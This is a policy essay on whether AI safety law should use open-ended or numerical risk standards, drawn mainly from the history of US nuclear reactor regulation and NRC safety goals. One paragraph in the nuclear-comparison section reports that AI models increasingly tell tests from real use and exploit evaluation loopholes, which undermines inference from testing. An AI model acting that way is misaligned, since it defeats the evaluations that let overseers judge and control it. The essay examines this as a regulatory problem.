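# Open-ended and numerical safety standards for regulating advanced AI

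## What a safety standard for advanced AI must settle

A safety standard is the part of a law that states how safe a dangerous technology must be before anyone may build or use it. Legislatures and regulators have written such standards in two main ways, as open-ended requirements and as numerical limits. The US Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear reactors and leaves the regulator to work out what "adequate" means. Aviation has a numerical standard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US limit of one chance in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely.

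Anyone drafting a law for advanced AI must choose between an open-ended standard and a numerical one. Suppose an official has to decide whether a developer may start a large training run or release a finished model. If the law allows this "only if protection is adequate", the official must decide what adequate means for this model. If the law instead requires that "the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000", the official must decide whether to believe an estimate of the chance of something that has never happened. Bills in Congress would create officials with roughly this job. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes one under which advanced models would need government approval before deployment. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, charges that the administration already stops frontier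 releases regularly, on "unspecified criteria". ARI is a party to the debate, but if the charge is right, the government is already blocking releases without a standard for deciding which ones to block.

### Advanced AI and the harms at issue

"Advanced AI" means general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what any model can do. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls models and systems "general-purpose" if they can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Koessler and colleagues add that a "frontier" system matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The systems that qualify therefore change as models improve, and GPT-4, which qualified in 2024, no longer does.

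Drafters who need a fixed criterion use proxies. ARI would cover developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of a training run) and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These thresholds determine which developers the law covers, but they do not measure harm. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute only as a first filter to identify models for closer examination.

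An advanced AI model could help someone without expertise make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 releases because testing could not rule this out. A model could also find and exploit weaknesses in software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyberattacks. Finally, a system could act outside its developer's control. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues called loss of control the more speculative concern. In September 2026, David Victor, a professor of public policy, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that new evidence was appearing almost every week that AI systems might spin out of control.

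None of this has yet reached the scale that catastrophe laws address. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note from November, finds no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths in the incidents that leading laboratories have recently disclosed. A regulator therefore has no catastrophes to count.

### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

Writers on AI policy use the word "threshold" loosely. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI called its limits on model capabilities "risk thresholds", although it did not define them by the likelihood and severity of harm. The table distinguishes four ideas.

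| Kind of rule | What it states | Example | Does it limit probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended standard | A requirement in general words, whose content a regulator or court settles later, case by case | "Protection of the public must be adequate" | Not in any stated amount |
| Severity threshold | How bad a harm must be to count | More than 50 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Capability threshold | A level of ability in a model that triggers set safeguards | The model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen | Only indirectly |
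| Quantitative safety target | A maximum probability or frequency of a defined harm | No more than 1 chance in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills over 50 people | Yes |

Severity thresholds mislead most easily because their figures make them look exact. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill that includes such thresholds. According to Baker Botts' summary, the government could seek to block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, near-term risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

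Suppose experts estimate that one model has a 1 in 10 chance per year of leading to an attack that kills 60 people, and that another has a 1 in 10 million chance. Both attacks exceed the draft's threshold of 50 deaths, so the threshold doesn't distinguish a model that almost nobody would release from one that almost nobody would stop. To distinguish them, a judge would have to decide what "foreseeable" and "near-term" mean. Despite its figures, the draft therefore sets an open-ended standard for how much risk is too much. The "duty of care" for AI firms that Senate negotiators want, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), is a more familiar example of an open-ended standard.

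Company policies have a similar gap. One developer defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the developer 0% on the criterion for expressing its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because it attached no probability to any specific risk.

Those policies mostly contain capability thresholds, the most common approach according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These thresholds are practical because a laboratory can test what a model can do far more easily than it can estimate how people will use it. But risk also depends on how the model is released. If a model passes the pathogen test in the table, its developer could offer it to 200 vetted research groups or post the weights (the file of numbers that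 makes up the trained model) for anyone to download, and the risk would differ even though the capability is the same.

Koessler and colleagues write that it also matters how many malicious people have the will and the means to use the model, and how well society has prepared. They found in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found the same in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Koessler and colleagues worry that neglecting likelihood makes thresholds too strict. It could just as easily make them too loose, and nobody can tell which without estimating how likely the harm is.

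### Risk, frequency and powers of ten

In safety regulation, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, most simply by multiplying the two. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that kills 1,000 people gives an expected loss of one life a year, and so does a machine that kills one person every year. Few people regard these risks as equivalent, but expected loss doesn't distinguish them. Koessler and colleagues observe that regulators mostly limit deaths by setting several pairs of values, each a death toll and its maximum frequency, so that the permitted frequency can fall as the death toll rises. For example, a hypothetical standard might allow accidents that kill 10 or more people at most once in 1,000 years, and accidents that kill 1,000 or more at most once in a million years.

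Frequency means the expected number of events per unit of time or use. Unlike a probability, it can exceed one, as when a town averages two house fires a year. For rare events the distinction hardly matters, because the two numbers are nearly equal. If events occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−λ), which is about 86% when λ = 2 but 0.000099995, or almost exactly λ, when λ = 0.0001.

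Powers of ten make such small numbers easier to handle. A probability of 10⁻⁴ is 1 in 10,000, 10⁻⁶ is 1 in a million, and lowering the exponent by one makes the event ten times rarer. Under the British nuclear limits that Koessler and colleagues cite, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶. Between such limits, the operator must usually reduce the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), typically until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A standard can therefore combine numerical limits with an open-ended requirement.

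An accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year happens once in 10,000 years on average, but it could happen in any year, and the chance over 50 years is about 0.5%. The risk also adds up across installations, so a hundred plants at 10⁻⁴ each would average one accident a century between them. A target therefore has to specify its unit. Aviation targets are per flight-hour, and the British nuclear limits are per plant-year. An AI law could set its limit per model, per developer or per year for the whole industry, and the same 10⁻⁴ would permit very different amounts of danger in each case.

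### From the legal phrase to the decision

Applying a safety law to a particular model involves a legal phrase, a risk limit, a risk estimate, evidence and a decision. Suppose the phrase is "adequate protection". A regulator gives it content by setting a limit, such as 10⁻⁴ a year on the risk of an attack that kills over 50 people with the model's help. The developer submits an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, supported by evidence that might include test results, records of smaller incidents and experts' judgements about how many people would attempt such an attack. Someone then decides whether the developer may release the model, must add safeguards first, or may not release it.

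Standard risk management follows much the same order. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organization first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies what could go wrong, analyses the likelihood and consequences, evaluates the result against the criteria, and reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

Disputes about a standard often concern only one link. In the example, the model passes because the estimate is below the limit. But if the evidence is so thin that the true figure could be ten times higher, the model may actually fail, and a more precise limit would not help. Even good evidence cannot settle how much risk a society should accept. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to make that choice, and CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that government agencies commonly make it for nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation.

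Even if a statute sets no numerical risk limit, someone still decides how much risk to accept. Anyone who releases a model accepts some risk. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01% rise in the chance that somebody will use its instructions to obtain a biological weapon. An official who finds protection "adequate" also accepts some level of risk without recording it, and a successor may accept a level ten times higher without anyone noticing. However, an open-ended standard lets the official allow for doubt about a risk estimate.

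Fixing a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to estimate the risk as low. Koessler and colleagues make both points and recommend that companies define risk limits, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. If risk estimates become more reliable, companies can give the risk limits more weight, but how much more depends on whether anyone can produce a trustworthy estimate for a system with almost no operating record.

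### The nuclear comparison and its limits

Nuclear power is the industry most often used as a comparison here. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that AI appears to pose risks as large and uncertain as nuclear power did when it was new. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Many of them concern weapons, arms races and international inspection, where the analogy attracts heavy criticism. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, for instance, argues that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector.

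Reactor safety is a narrower subject, and that objection mostly doesn't apply to it. It is especially useful for choosing between an open-ended standard and a numerical one because American reactors have operated for decades under an open-ended statute supplemented by numerical goals.

Industries other than nuclear power may also offer useful precedents. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched US federal agencies for such precedents and scored the agencies on factors including staff expertise and how often their regulations mention risk assessment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission scored in the 98th percentile, behind the Environmental Protection Agency and several financial regulators. Word counts are a crude measure, and the paper presents the ranking only as a guide to cases worth studying.

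People also draw different lessons from nuclear reactors. Writing in the Los Angeles Times, Victor is most impressed by the peer review that nuclear firms organized among themselves after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. They did this through an institute, and Victor sits on its advisory board.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, since it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Several of the differences affect whether a numerical target could work. A reactor stays at a known address and changes little from year to year, whereas a model is software that others can copy, adapt and build into their own products. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on where to draw the boundary of such a system. Hatz also points to the speed of AI progress, the dominance of private companies where the state controlled early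 nuclear work, and the lack of agreement about what the risks are.

Engineers also know a good deal about how reactors fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes how nuclear analysts estimate the frequency of component failures from historical data, component tests and expert judgement, and how the industry backs up these calculations with conservative design rules that do not depend on probabilities. A neural network has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates. Expert judgement is the easiest of the three sources to apply to AI, but it is also the hardest to check.

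An AI system may also itself act as an adversary. Nuclear reactors have human adversaries, such as saboteurs, but their valves do not behave differently when inspected. An engineer who tests 1,000 valves under realistic conditions can therefore treat the results as a fair sample of how such valves will perform in the plant. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, its test results may not be a fair sample of its behavior after release, so regulators cannot simply infer a failure rate from them.

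## How "adequate protection" works in United States nuclear law

No commercial power reactor had yet run in the United States in 1954, so there was no domestic record of how often they failed. The Atomic Energy Act of that year opened a government monopoly to private companies and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of licensing their reactors. Under section 182(a), the AEC had to find that a reactor "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" before the reactor could operate. The phrase appears within a sentence about the information an applicant must submit.

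The AEC's regulations restated the standard in equally open terms, requiring "reasonable assurance" that a reactor could operate "without undue risk" to the public. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work, equates "no undue risk" with adequate protection. Adequate protection concerns how safe the reactor must be, and "reasonable assurance" adds a separate requirement about how sure the regulator must be that it is that safe. An application can therefore fail because the reactor is too dangerous or because the applicant has too little evidence. Neither the Act nor these regulations give a number for the acceptable risk or the required certainty.

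### Why Congress left the standard open

The Act does not explain why Congress left the phrase undefined, but the NRC history finds that Congress expected the AEC to use its technical expertise to give the phrase practical meaning. Congress seems to have had little alternative, because there were no commercial accidents to learn from, and no method existed for calculating the risk of an American power reactor until the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. If the Act had allowed at most one serious accident in 10,000 years of operation, neither applicants nor officials could have determined whether a reactor met the limit.

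Congress also wanted a nuclear industry. For reactors used in research and development, the Act required the AEC to impose only the minimum regulation it needed to meet its duties. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) quotes a commissioner who feared in 1955 that the benefits of nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC had to both promote and police the industry, and the open-ended phrase "adequate protection" left it largely to the agency to decide how to balance the two.

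### How the regulator gave the phrase content

In a 1956 letter to Congress, the AEC said that public safety depended on recognizing every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material, reducing the probability of those accidents to "an acceptable minimum", and protecting the public if one happened anyway. The AEC did not say in the letter what probability was acceptable.

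In practice, the AEC mostly required applicants to show that a reactor could go through the worst accident its reviewers considered credible, known as the design basis accident, without harming the public. For water-cooled reactors, the most demanding case was a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Even after the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat and can melt the fuel if water no longer covers it. Reviewers also assumed that the plant lost its outside electricity and that its most important pump, generator or other active component failed. The designer then had to calculate, with pessimistic assumptions, whether emergency cooling would protect the core and whether the containment building would withstand the steam. If the calculation showed that both would work, the design passed this part of the review regardless of how likely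 the pipe break was.

The AEC added independent layers of protection, an approach called defense in depth, in case its engineers had misjudged one of them. One example is the Fermi reactor, which a private company proposed in 1956 for a site about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961) describes it, eight safety rods hung over the core from an electromagnet and would drop in automatically if the reaction rose to a dangerous level. Concrete, graphite and steel surrounded the reactor underground. The building above it had a steel shield that could contain an explosion equal to 1,000 pounds of TNT, more than any expert witness thought at all likely.

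Layers like these help most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If three layers each fail independently once in every 100 emergencies, all three fail together once in a million emergencies. Joint failure is far more likely if a single event, such as an earthquake, can both break a pipe and disable the backup pumps. The AEC had no data for such a calculation in the 1950s, so it relied on pessimistic assumptions and extra barriers without working out how much risk remained.

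By the early 1970s, the AEC had turned much of the open standard into rules that an engineer could check. *Nader v. Ray* (1973), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how this happened for emergency cooling. The Act required adequate protection, and AEC regulations required every water-cooled reactor to have a system that would provide "abundant emergency cooling". In 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria for these systems and prescribed the mathematical models that companies had to use to show compliance. Reviewers of this part of the plant then had to check whether a specified calculation gave an acceptable result, rather than decide what "adequate" meant.

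Jamali (2015), a former senior adviser at the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons complex, explains that a plant that complies with the NRC's requirements is presumed to provide adequate protection. Reactor operators therefore normally work to detailed rules, and the open-ended phrase "adequate protection" matters when someone has reason to think those rules are wrong.

### How sure the regulator must be

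The Fermi reactor's license was the first under the 1954 Act to be contested in court. The reactor was a fast breeder, a relatively new type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. The AEC issued a provisional construction permit even though its own safety advisers had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could operate safely. Three labor unions objected, and in 1960 an appeals court ruled that the AEC had to be as sure of the reactor's safety before construction as before operation.

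The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling, with two justices dissenting. The AEC could allow construction once it had reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could operate safely at the site, and could postpone its definitive finding until the company applied to run the finished plant. The majority reasoned that reactors were "fast-developing and fast-changing", and that the company might solve some open problems during construction. Even with an operating license, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each step. The AEC could therefore require more evidence for a license as the danger increased.

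Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought this would not work in practice. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency would want to be responsible for a useless plant. The majority answered that the AEC had no authority to consider the company's investment, and that the court could not assume the AEC would break the law. This answer is more convincing about the AEC's powers than about how officials behave under pressure. Longstreth and colleagues report that the AEC's chairman had told Congress he would attend the Fermi groundbreaking before the review was complete. A law that licensed an AI training run first and the model's release later would raise the same difficulty, since the developer would have spent most of its money before anyone could test the finished model.

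Fermi eventually operated, and after it reached full power a fault in its cooling system melted two of its 103 fuel assemblies. No radiation escaped. Longstreth and colleagues note that the accident did not seriously test the reactor's layers of protection, so it provides little evidence about whether the AEC or Douglas judged the risk correctly.

In *Nader v. Ray*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to make the AEC revoke the licenses of 20 reactors that were already running. They argued that the AEC's scientific advisers almost unanimously doubted that the 1971 criteria would ensure effective emergency cooling. The court held that it had no jurisdiction and that the plaintiffs should have gone to the AEC first. Its comments on adequate protection were therefore not needed to decide the case, but regulators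 still cite them. The judge wrote that the Act does not require perfect safety, and that what counts as reasonable assurance of adequate protection changes "as the state of the nuclear safety art advances".

The AEC also declined to shut the plants, and a federal appeals court upheld that refusal in 1975 in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. The court quoted the regulator's explanation that it imposed overlapping protections because it recognized the risk of such an accident, but could not claim absolute assurance. Judges in both cases therefore let experts decide how much doubt was acceptable. By then, the AEC's hearings on emergency cooling had already filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript.

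### The growth of requirements, 1965–1979

Utilities began ordering reactors faster than the AEC could review them. In the second half of the 1960s, its licensing and inspection caseload grew about sixfold while its regulatory staff grew by 50%, so each employee had roughly four times as much work. Longstreth and colleagues put the average wait for a construction permit at 13 months in 1966 and 37 months in 1970. According to other figures, the wait rose less, from about a year in 1965 to over 18 months in 1970.

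The reviews also produced more requirements. The AEC demanded stronger supports against earthquakes, better fire protection and more distance between the cables of backup systems, often after construction had begun. In 1970, when dozens of reactors were already under construction, it added quality-assurance rules that required extensive paperwork even for simple parts. By 1976 one reactor had accumulated 64 required upgrades. Construction costs began to rise sharply in the same decade.

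The vagueness of the standard is one plausible cause. The word "adequate" set no point at which a plant was safe enough, so anyone with a new concern could argue for another pump or barrier, and a company with a half-built plant had little reason to resist. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in the 1980s that separate units of the NRC's staff had raised concerns that utilities believed they had to address to get approval. In these cases the NRC did not analyze benefits and costs in detail, and it later found that such changes to plants had not always made them safer.

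But the Act was just as vague in 1965, when permits took about a year, so its wording cannot explain the change by itself. Reactors had changed a great deal. Manufacturers sold larger designs before anyone had much experience with the smaller ones, and utilities customized their plants, so reviewers had to study each one separately. A numerical limit would have required the same work, because a plant's chance of failure depends on how its pipes and pumps are arranged.

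Some of the delay came from a different law, the National Environmental Policy Act. In the early 1970s, a federal court ruled that the act required the AEC to analyze the environmental effects of every licensing decision. Longstreth and colleagues estimate that this added about two years to all the decisions then pending. Opponents also became more active, and the number of hearings with a major intervention rose from one in 1966 to nine in 1970. Both open-ended standards and risk estimates give opponents plenty to argue about.

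Economic conditions also hurt the industry. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates reached double figures by the end of the decade. Weak demand is a better explanation for the cancelled reactors than for the high cost of the remaining ones. Interest added directly to that cost and made every delay more expensive.

The Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania shows how much delay could matter. Its first reactor received a construction permit in 1970 and an operating license six years later. Its second received a permit in 1974 and a license thirteen years later. At 10% interest, a dollar borrowed on the day of the permit would become a debt of about $1.77 after six years and $3.45 after thirteen. Companies borrow gradually, so the real gap was smaller. New safety requirements, including those after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, prolonged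 construction, and interest made each extra year more expensive. Historians therefore cannot simply assign one share of the cost to regulation and another to interest rates.

The open standard probably allowed requirements to grow but did not start the growth. A numerical limit probably would not have stopped it, because before 1975 reviewers had no accepted way to calculate whether a reactor met such a limit, and so could not tell whether the next upgrade was necessary. A promise not to change the engineering rules once construction had begun would have given companies more certainty, but it would also have left newly discovered weaknesses in place.

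### The backfit rule

In 1970 the AEC tried to control late changes by adopting a rule on "backfits", meaning changes that the regulator requires at a plant it has already licensed for construction or operation. The AEC could order a backfit that would provide "substantial, additional protection" that public safety required. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island later complained that the rule had not led the NRC to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. The chairman of an NRC task force made the opposite complaint in 1985, writing that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and in some cases might have made the public less safe.

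The NRC responded that year by adding a cost test. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the Act never allowed the NRC to consider cost when ordering a backfit. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument but still struck down the rule, and its ruling divided nuclear safety requirements into two levels.

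Adequate protection is the mandatory level of safety. The NRC must decide what it requires and enforce it without considering cost, even if the owner cannot afford the work. The D.C. Circuit stressed that this level is almost certainly not "zero risk". Another section of the Act allows the NRC to demand more than adequate protection "to minimize danger to life or property". The court reasoned that because the NRC need not use that power at all, it may weigh costs against benefits when deciding whether to use it. The court struck down the 1985 rule because the NRC had said in court that it would apply the cost test when setting a new standard of "no undue risk".

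The reason for excluding cost goes back to *Maine Yankee*, a 1973 decision in which the AEC refused to weigh a plant's benefits against its dangers. The AEC argued that people's need for electricity does not make a reactor safer. That is true, but the need may still affect how much risk people should accept.

Judge Williams, who agreed with much of the 1987 result, made this objection. He imagined a severe energy shortage in which an expensive safety measure might save a modest number of lives while the loss of nuclear power caused more deaths through economic disruption. He thought cost should then affect what counts as adequate, but he considered the scenario remote and saw no need for the court to rule on the point. He was equally critical of the idea that cost should never count, because some improvements are cheap to include in a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one, and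 the NRC would have to require them everywhere or nowhere.

The NRC issued a revised rule in 1988, which keeps the two levels apart:

| Reason for the upgrade | When the NRC can order it | Does the cost test apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The plant does not comply with its license or an existing rule | When the upgrade is necessary for compliance | No |
| The plant does not provide adequate protection | Always; the NRC must order it | No |
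| The NRC is defining or redefining what is adequate | When the new definition requires the upgrade | No |
| The plant is adequately safe but could be safer | Only if the safety gain is substantial and justifies the cost | Yes |

Suppose new research shows that an earthquake could disable the backup pumps at an old reactor, and that stronger pumps would cost $40 million. If the NRC concludes that the plant needs them for adequate protection, it must order them, even if the owner would rather close the plant. If it concludes that the plant is already adequately safe, it can order them only if it shows that they would improve safety substantially and that the improvement is worth $40 million, so it could not require a small improvement even if it were cheap.

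Whether the NRC can consider cost therefore depends on whether the pumps are necessary for adequate protection, and the rule does not say how to decide that. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, arguing that the NRC had to adopt "objective criteria" for separating necessary upgrades from optional ones. It feared that without them, the NRC could still let cost influence its decisions about what was necessary. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule without such criteria but left the group free to challenge particular uses of it. Jamali concludes that Congress, the NRC and the courts have all deliberately left the meaning of adequate protection to the NRC's judgement in each case.

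The group's concern seems justified, because commissioners don't have to state what level of risk separates the two categories. A commissioner who thinks the new pumps are too expensive can decide that the plant is adequate without them, so the cost test applies, and one who wants the pumps but doubts they would pass the test can call them necessary. Jamali quotes William Ostendorff, a former NRC commissioner, as saying that most issues before the commission come down to how much risk it is willing to accept. A published number would make such decisions easier to check. Jamali explains that the NRC has not adopted one as its definition of adequate protection mainly because risk calculations are uncertain, although it has used numerical safety goals as a guide since 1986.

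### Acting on new knowledge

The open-ended phrase let the regulator respond to new evidence without waiting for Congress, which is the best argument for it. Around 1970, small-scale tests suggested that emergency cooling water might run out through a broken pipe before it reached the core. The AEC set interim criteria for emergency cooling in 1971 and applied them to existing plants as well as new ones, so some owners had to make expensive changes. If Congress had written the engineering practice of 1954 into the Act, it would have had to amend the Act before the AEC could set these criteria.

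A numerical limit can also accommodate new evidence, because a worrying test result raises the estimated risk and may push a plant over the limit, but this works only if someone can estimate roughly how much the risk has risen. The AEC could not do that in 1971. Under the open standard, it only had to judge that the old assurance was no longer reasonable. For a technology whose risks nobody can yet calculate well, this is the open standard's most important advantage.

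The same freedom allowed the AEC to do less than the evidence warranted. It at first withheld unwelcome results from the cooling tests in the hope that further research would reverse them, which it had reason to want because it also had a duty to promote nuclear power. Congress eventually decided that one agency should not do both jobs, and in 1974 it gave promotion to a new energy agency and safety to the NRC. It kept the words "adequate protection" in the law.

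## The numerical goals the nuclear regulator set beside the law

By the late 1970s the NRC had a method for estimating a reactor's risk but had never stated how much risk was acceptable. It did so in 1986 in the Safety Goal Policy Statement, which is separate from the Atomic Energy Act and the NRC's binding rules. The statement sets out how little additional risk a reactor should pose to people nearby, and the NRC has not changed it since.

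### How the NRC arrived at its goals

Engineers proposed numerical goals long before the NRC adopted any. According to the NRC's history of the goals, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority suggested in 1967 that the acceptable frequency of an accident should depend on how much radioactive iodine it would release. In 1973 the AEC's staff suggested that serious accidents, meaning any that exceeded the radiation doses in the rules on reactor sites, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the regulator's panel of safety advisers, proposed the same frequency for worse accidents, those about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized airliner.

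After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. The ACRS sent the NRC a trial scheme the next year. For each risk, the scheme set a lower figure as a goal and an upper figure above which the NRC would reject the plant. Owners would also have to keep improving a plant as long as the improvements cost less than about $1 million per cancer death prevented, or $5 million per early death prevented.

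Other proposals show how much room there was for disagreement. The reactor company General Atomic drew up two alternative limits for accidents that happen once in 10,000 reactor-years, one of 100 eventual cancer deaths and one of 0.1. The limits reflected different attitudes to nuclear risk, and nobody could have chosen between them on engineering grounds.

The NRC adopted a trial version of its own goals in 1983. For two years its staff could not use them to license plants, and nobody could argue about them in hearings. The staff compared a few past decisions with the goals and found that the decisions were mostly consistent with them, though the result depended on how it applied the goals and treated uncertainty. In August 1986 the commissioners who head the agency adopted the final version.

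The nuclear regulator's safety policy contains two qualitative goals. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. The risk to society should be comparable to or lower than the risk from competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. "Significant" is about as vague as the law's "adequate", so the commissioners added two quantitative health objectives.

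### The health objectives

Both objectives cap the risk from a reactor at 0.1% of a risk that people already face. One covers prompt deaths from reactor accidents among people living within 1 mile of the plant, and compares them with deaths from other accidents. The other covers cancer deaths from the plant's operation among people within 10 miles, and compares them with cancer deaths from all other causes.

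The objectives give only a percentage, so an analyst has to supply the death rates. In the United States, accidents kill about 5 people in 10,000 each year and cancer kills about 2 in 1,000. The limits are therefore:

- for prompt death, 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or 5 in 10 million
- for death from cancer, 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or 2 in a million

The nuclear industry's 2019 guidance for advanced reactors uses the same two figures. Among 2,000 people living within a mile of a reactor, other accidents kill about one person a year. A reactor that barely met the objective would add an average of one prompt death every thousand years.

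The commissioners thought 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry about it. They added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The objectives therefore do not identify a level of risk that is too high.

The estimated risk also depends on whose risk the analyst averages. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, an area 25 times as large as the area within 10 miles. If people live evenly across the larger area and nearly all the radiation falls within 10 miles, the wider average makes the risk look about 25 times smaller. The final version uses 10 miles because most of the significant exposure would occur within that distance.

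Each objective limits the average person's risk, so the number of people at risk doesn't affect whether a reactor meets it. Suppose a reactor gives everyone living within a mile a 4 × 10⁻⁷ chance of prompt death each year. It meets the objective whether 100 or 10,000 people live there, although the expected number of deaths is a hundred times higher in the larger community.

The objectives also leave out harms that the NRC did not know how to calculate, including land contamination and sabotage. In 1997 the staff pointed to Chernobyl as evidence that contaminated land could be a major harm to society, but three years later they advised against a numerical goal for it because their methods for predicting the damage were too weak. The NRC left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Omitting sabotage is a serious gap in the precedent for AI, where deliberate misuse is one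 of the main concerns.

### Surrogate measures that engineers could calculate

To test a reactor directly against a health objective, an analyst has to follow each possible accident from the first equipment failure to the deaths it might cause. The analyst must estimate whether the fuel melts, whether the containment building holds, which way the wind blows and how quickly people leave. Each step adds uncertainty, and the later ones depend on the site as well as the reactor. The NRC therefore looked for surrogate measures that an analyst could calculate from the earlier steps.

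One numerical goal was for core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel. Under the 1983 trial policy, a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. An industry group had proposed the same figure in 1981, reasoning that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island should happen only once in several decades across all American reactors. The commissioners dropped the figure from the final policy, but in 1990 they endorsed it as a "very useful" benchmark for the staff.

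The NRC had more trouble finding a measure for accidents in which radioactive material escapes. The 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". In 1989 the staff suggested defining a large release as any that could cause one early death outside the plant.

A rough calculation shows the problem with this definition. Suppose 1,000 people live within a mile and a release kills one of them. Each person then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the victim. If such releases happen once in a million years, each person's yearly risk is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. The health objective allows 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher.

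The NRC wanted a simpler way to check the health objectives. In 1990 the commissioners believed that the large-release figure was within a factor of ten of those objectives. Three years later the staff concluded that any workable definition of a large release would make the figure several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives. Nobody had decided to adopt so strict a goal, and the NRC gave up trying to write a definition.

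In 1995, the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, proposed a more usable measure called "large early release frequency". It covers only accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes early. The NRC's staff adopted the measure in 1997 and defined "early" as before people nearby have had time to evacuate. The staff worked out from existing risk studies that a limit of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year would meet the objective for prompt deaths.

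Dividing each health objective by its surrogate shows what has to be true for the surrogate to work:

- 5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 0.05, so a large early release must give the average person within a mile no more than a 5% chance of prompt death.
- 2 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.02, so core damage must give the average person within 10 miles no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer.

A new type of reactor that released more dangerous material after core damage could meet the surrogate limit and still miss the health objective.

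| Measure | Figure per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death, average person within 1 mile | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Follows from the 1986 health objective |
| Cancer death, average person within 10 miles | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Follows from the 1986 health objective |
| Large release | 10⁻⁶ | Proposed in the 1986 policy; the NRC never settled a definition |
| Core damage | 10⁻⁴ | Benchmark in staff guidance |
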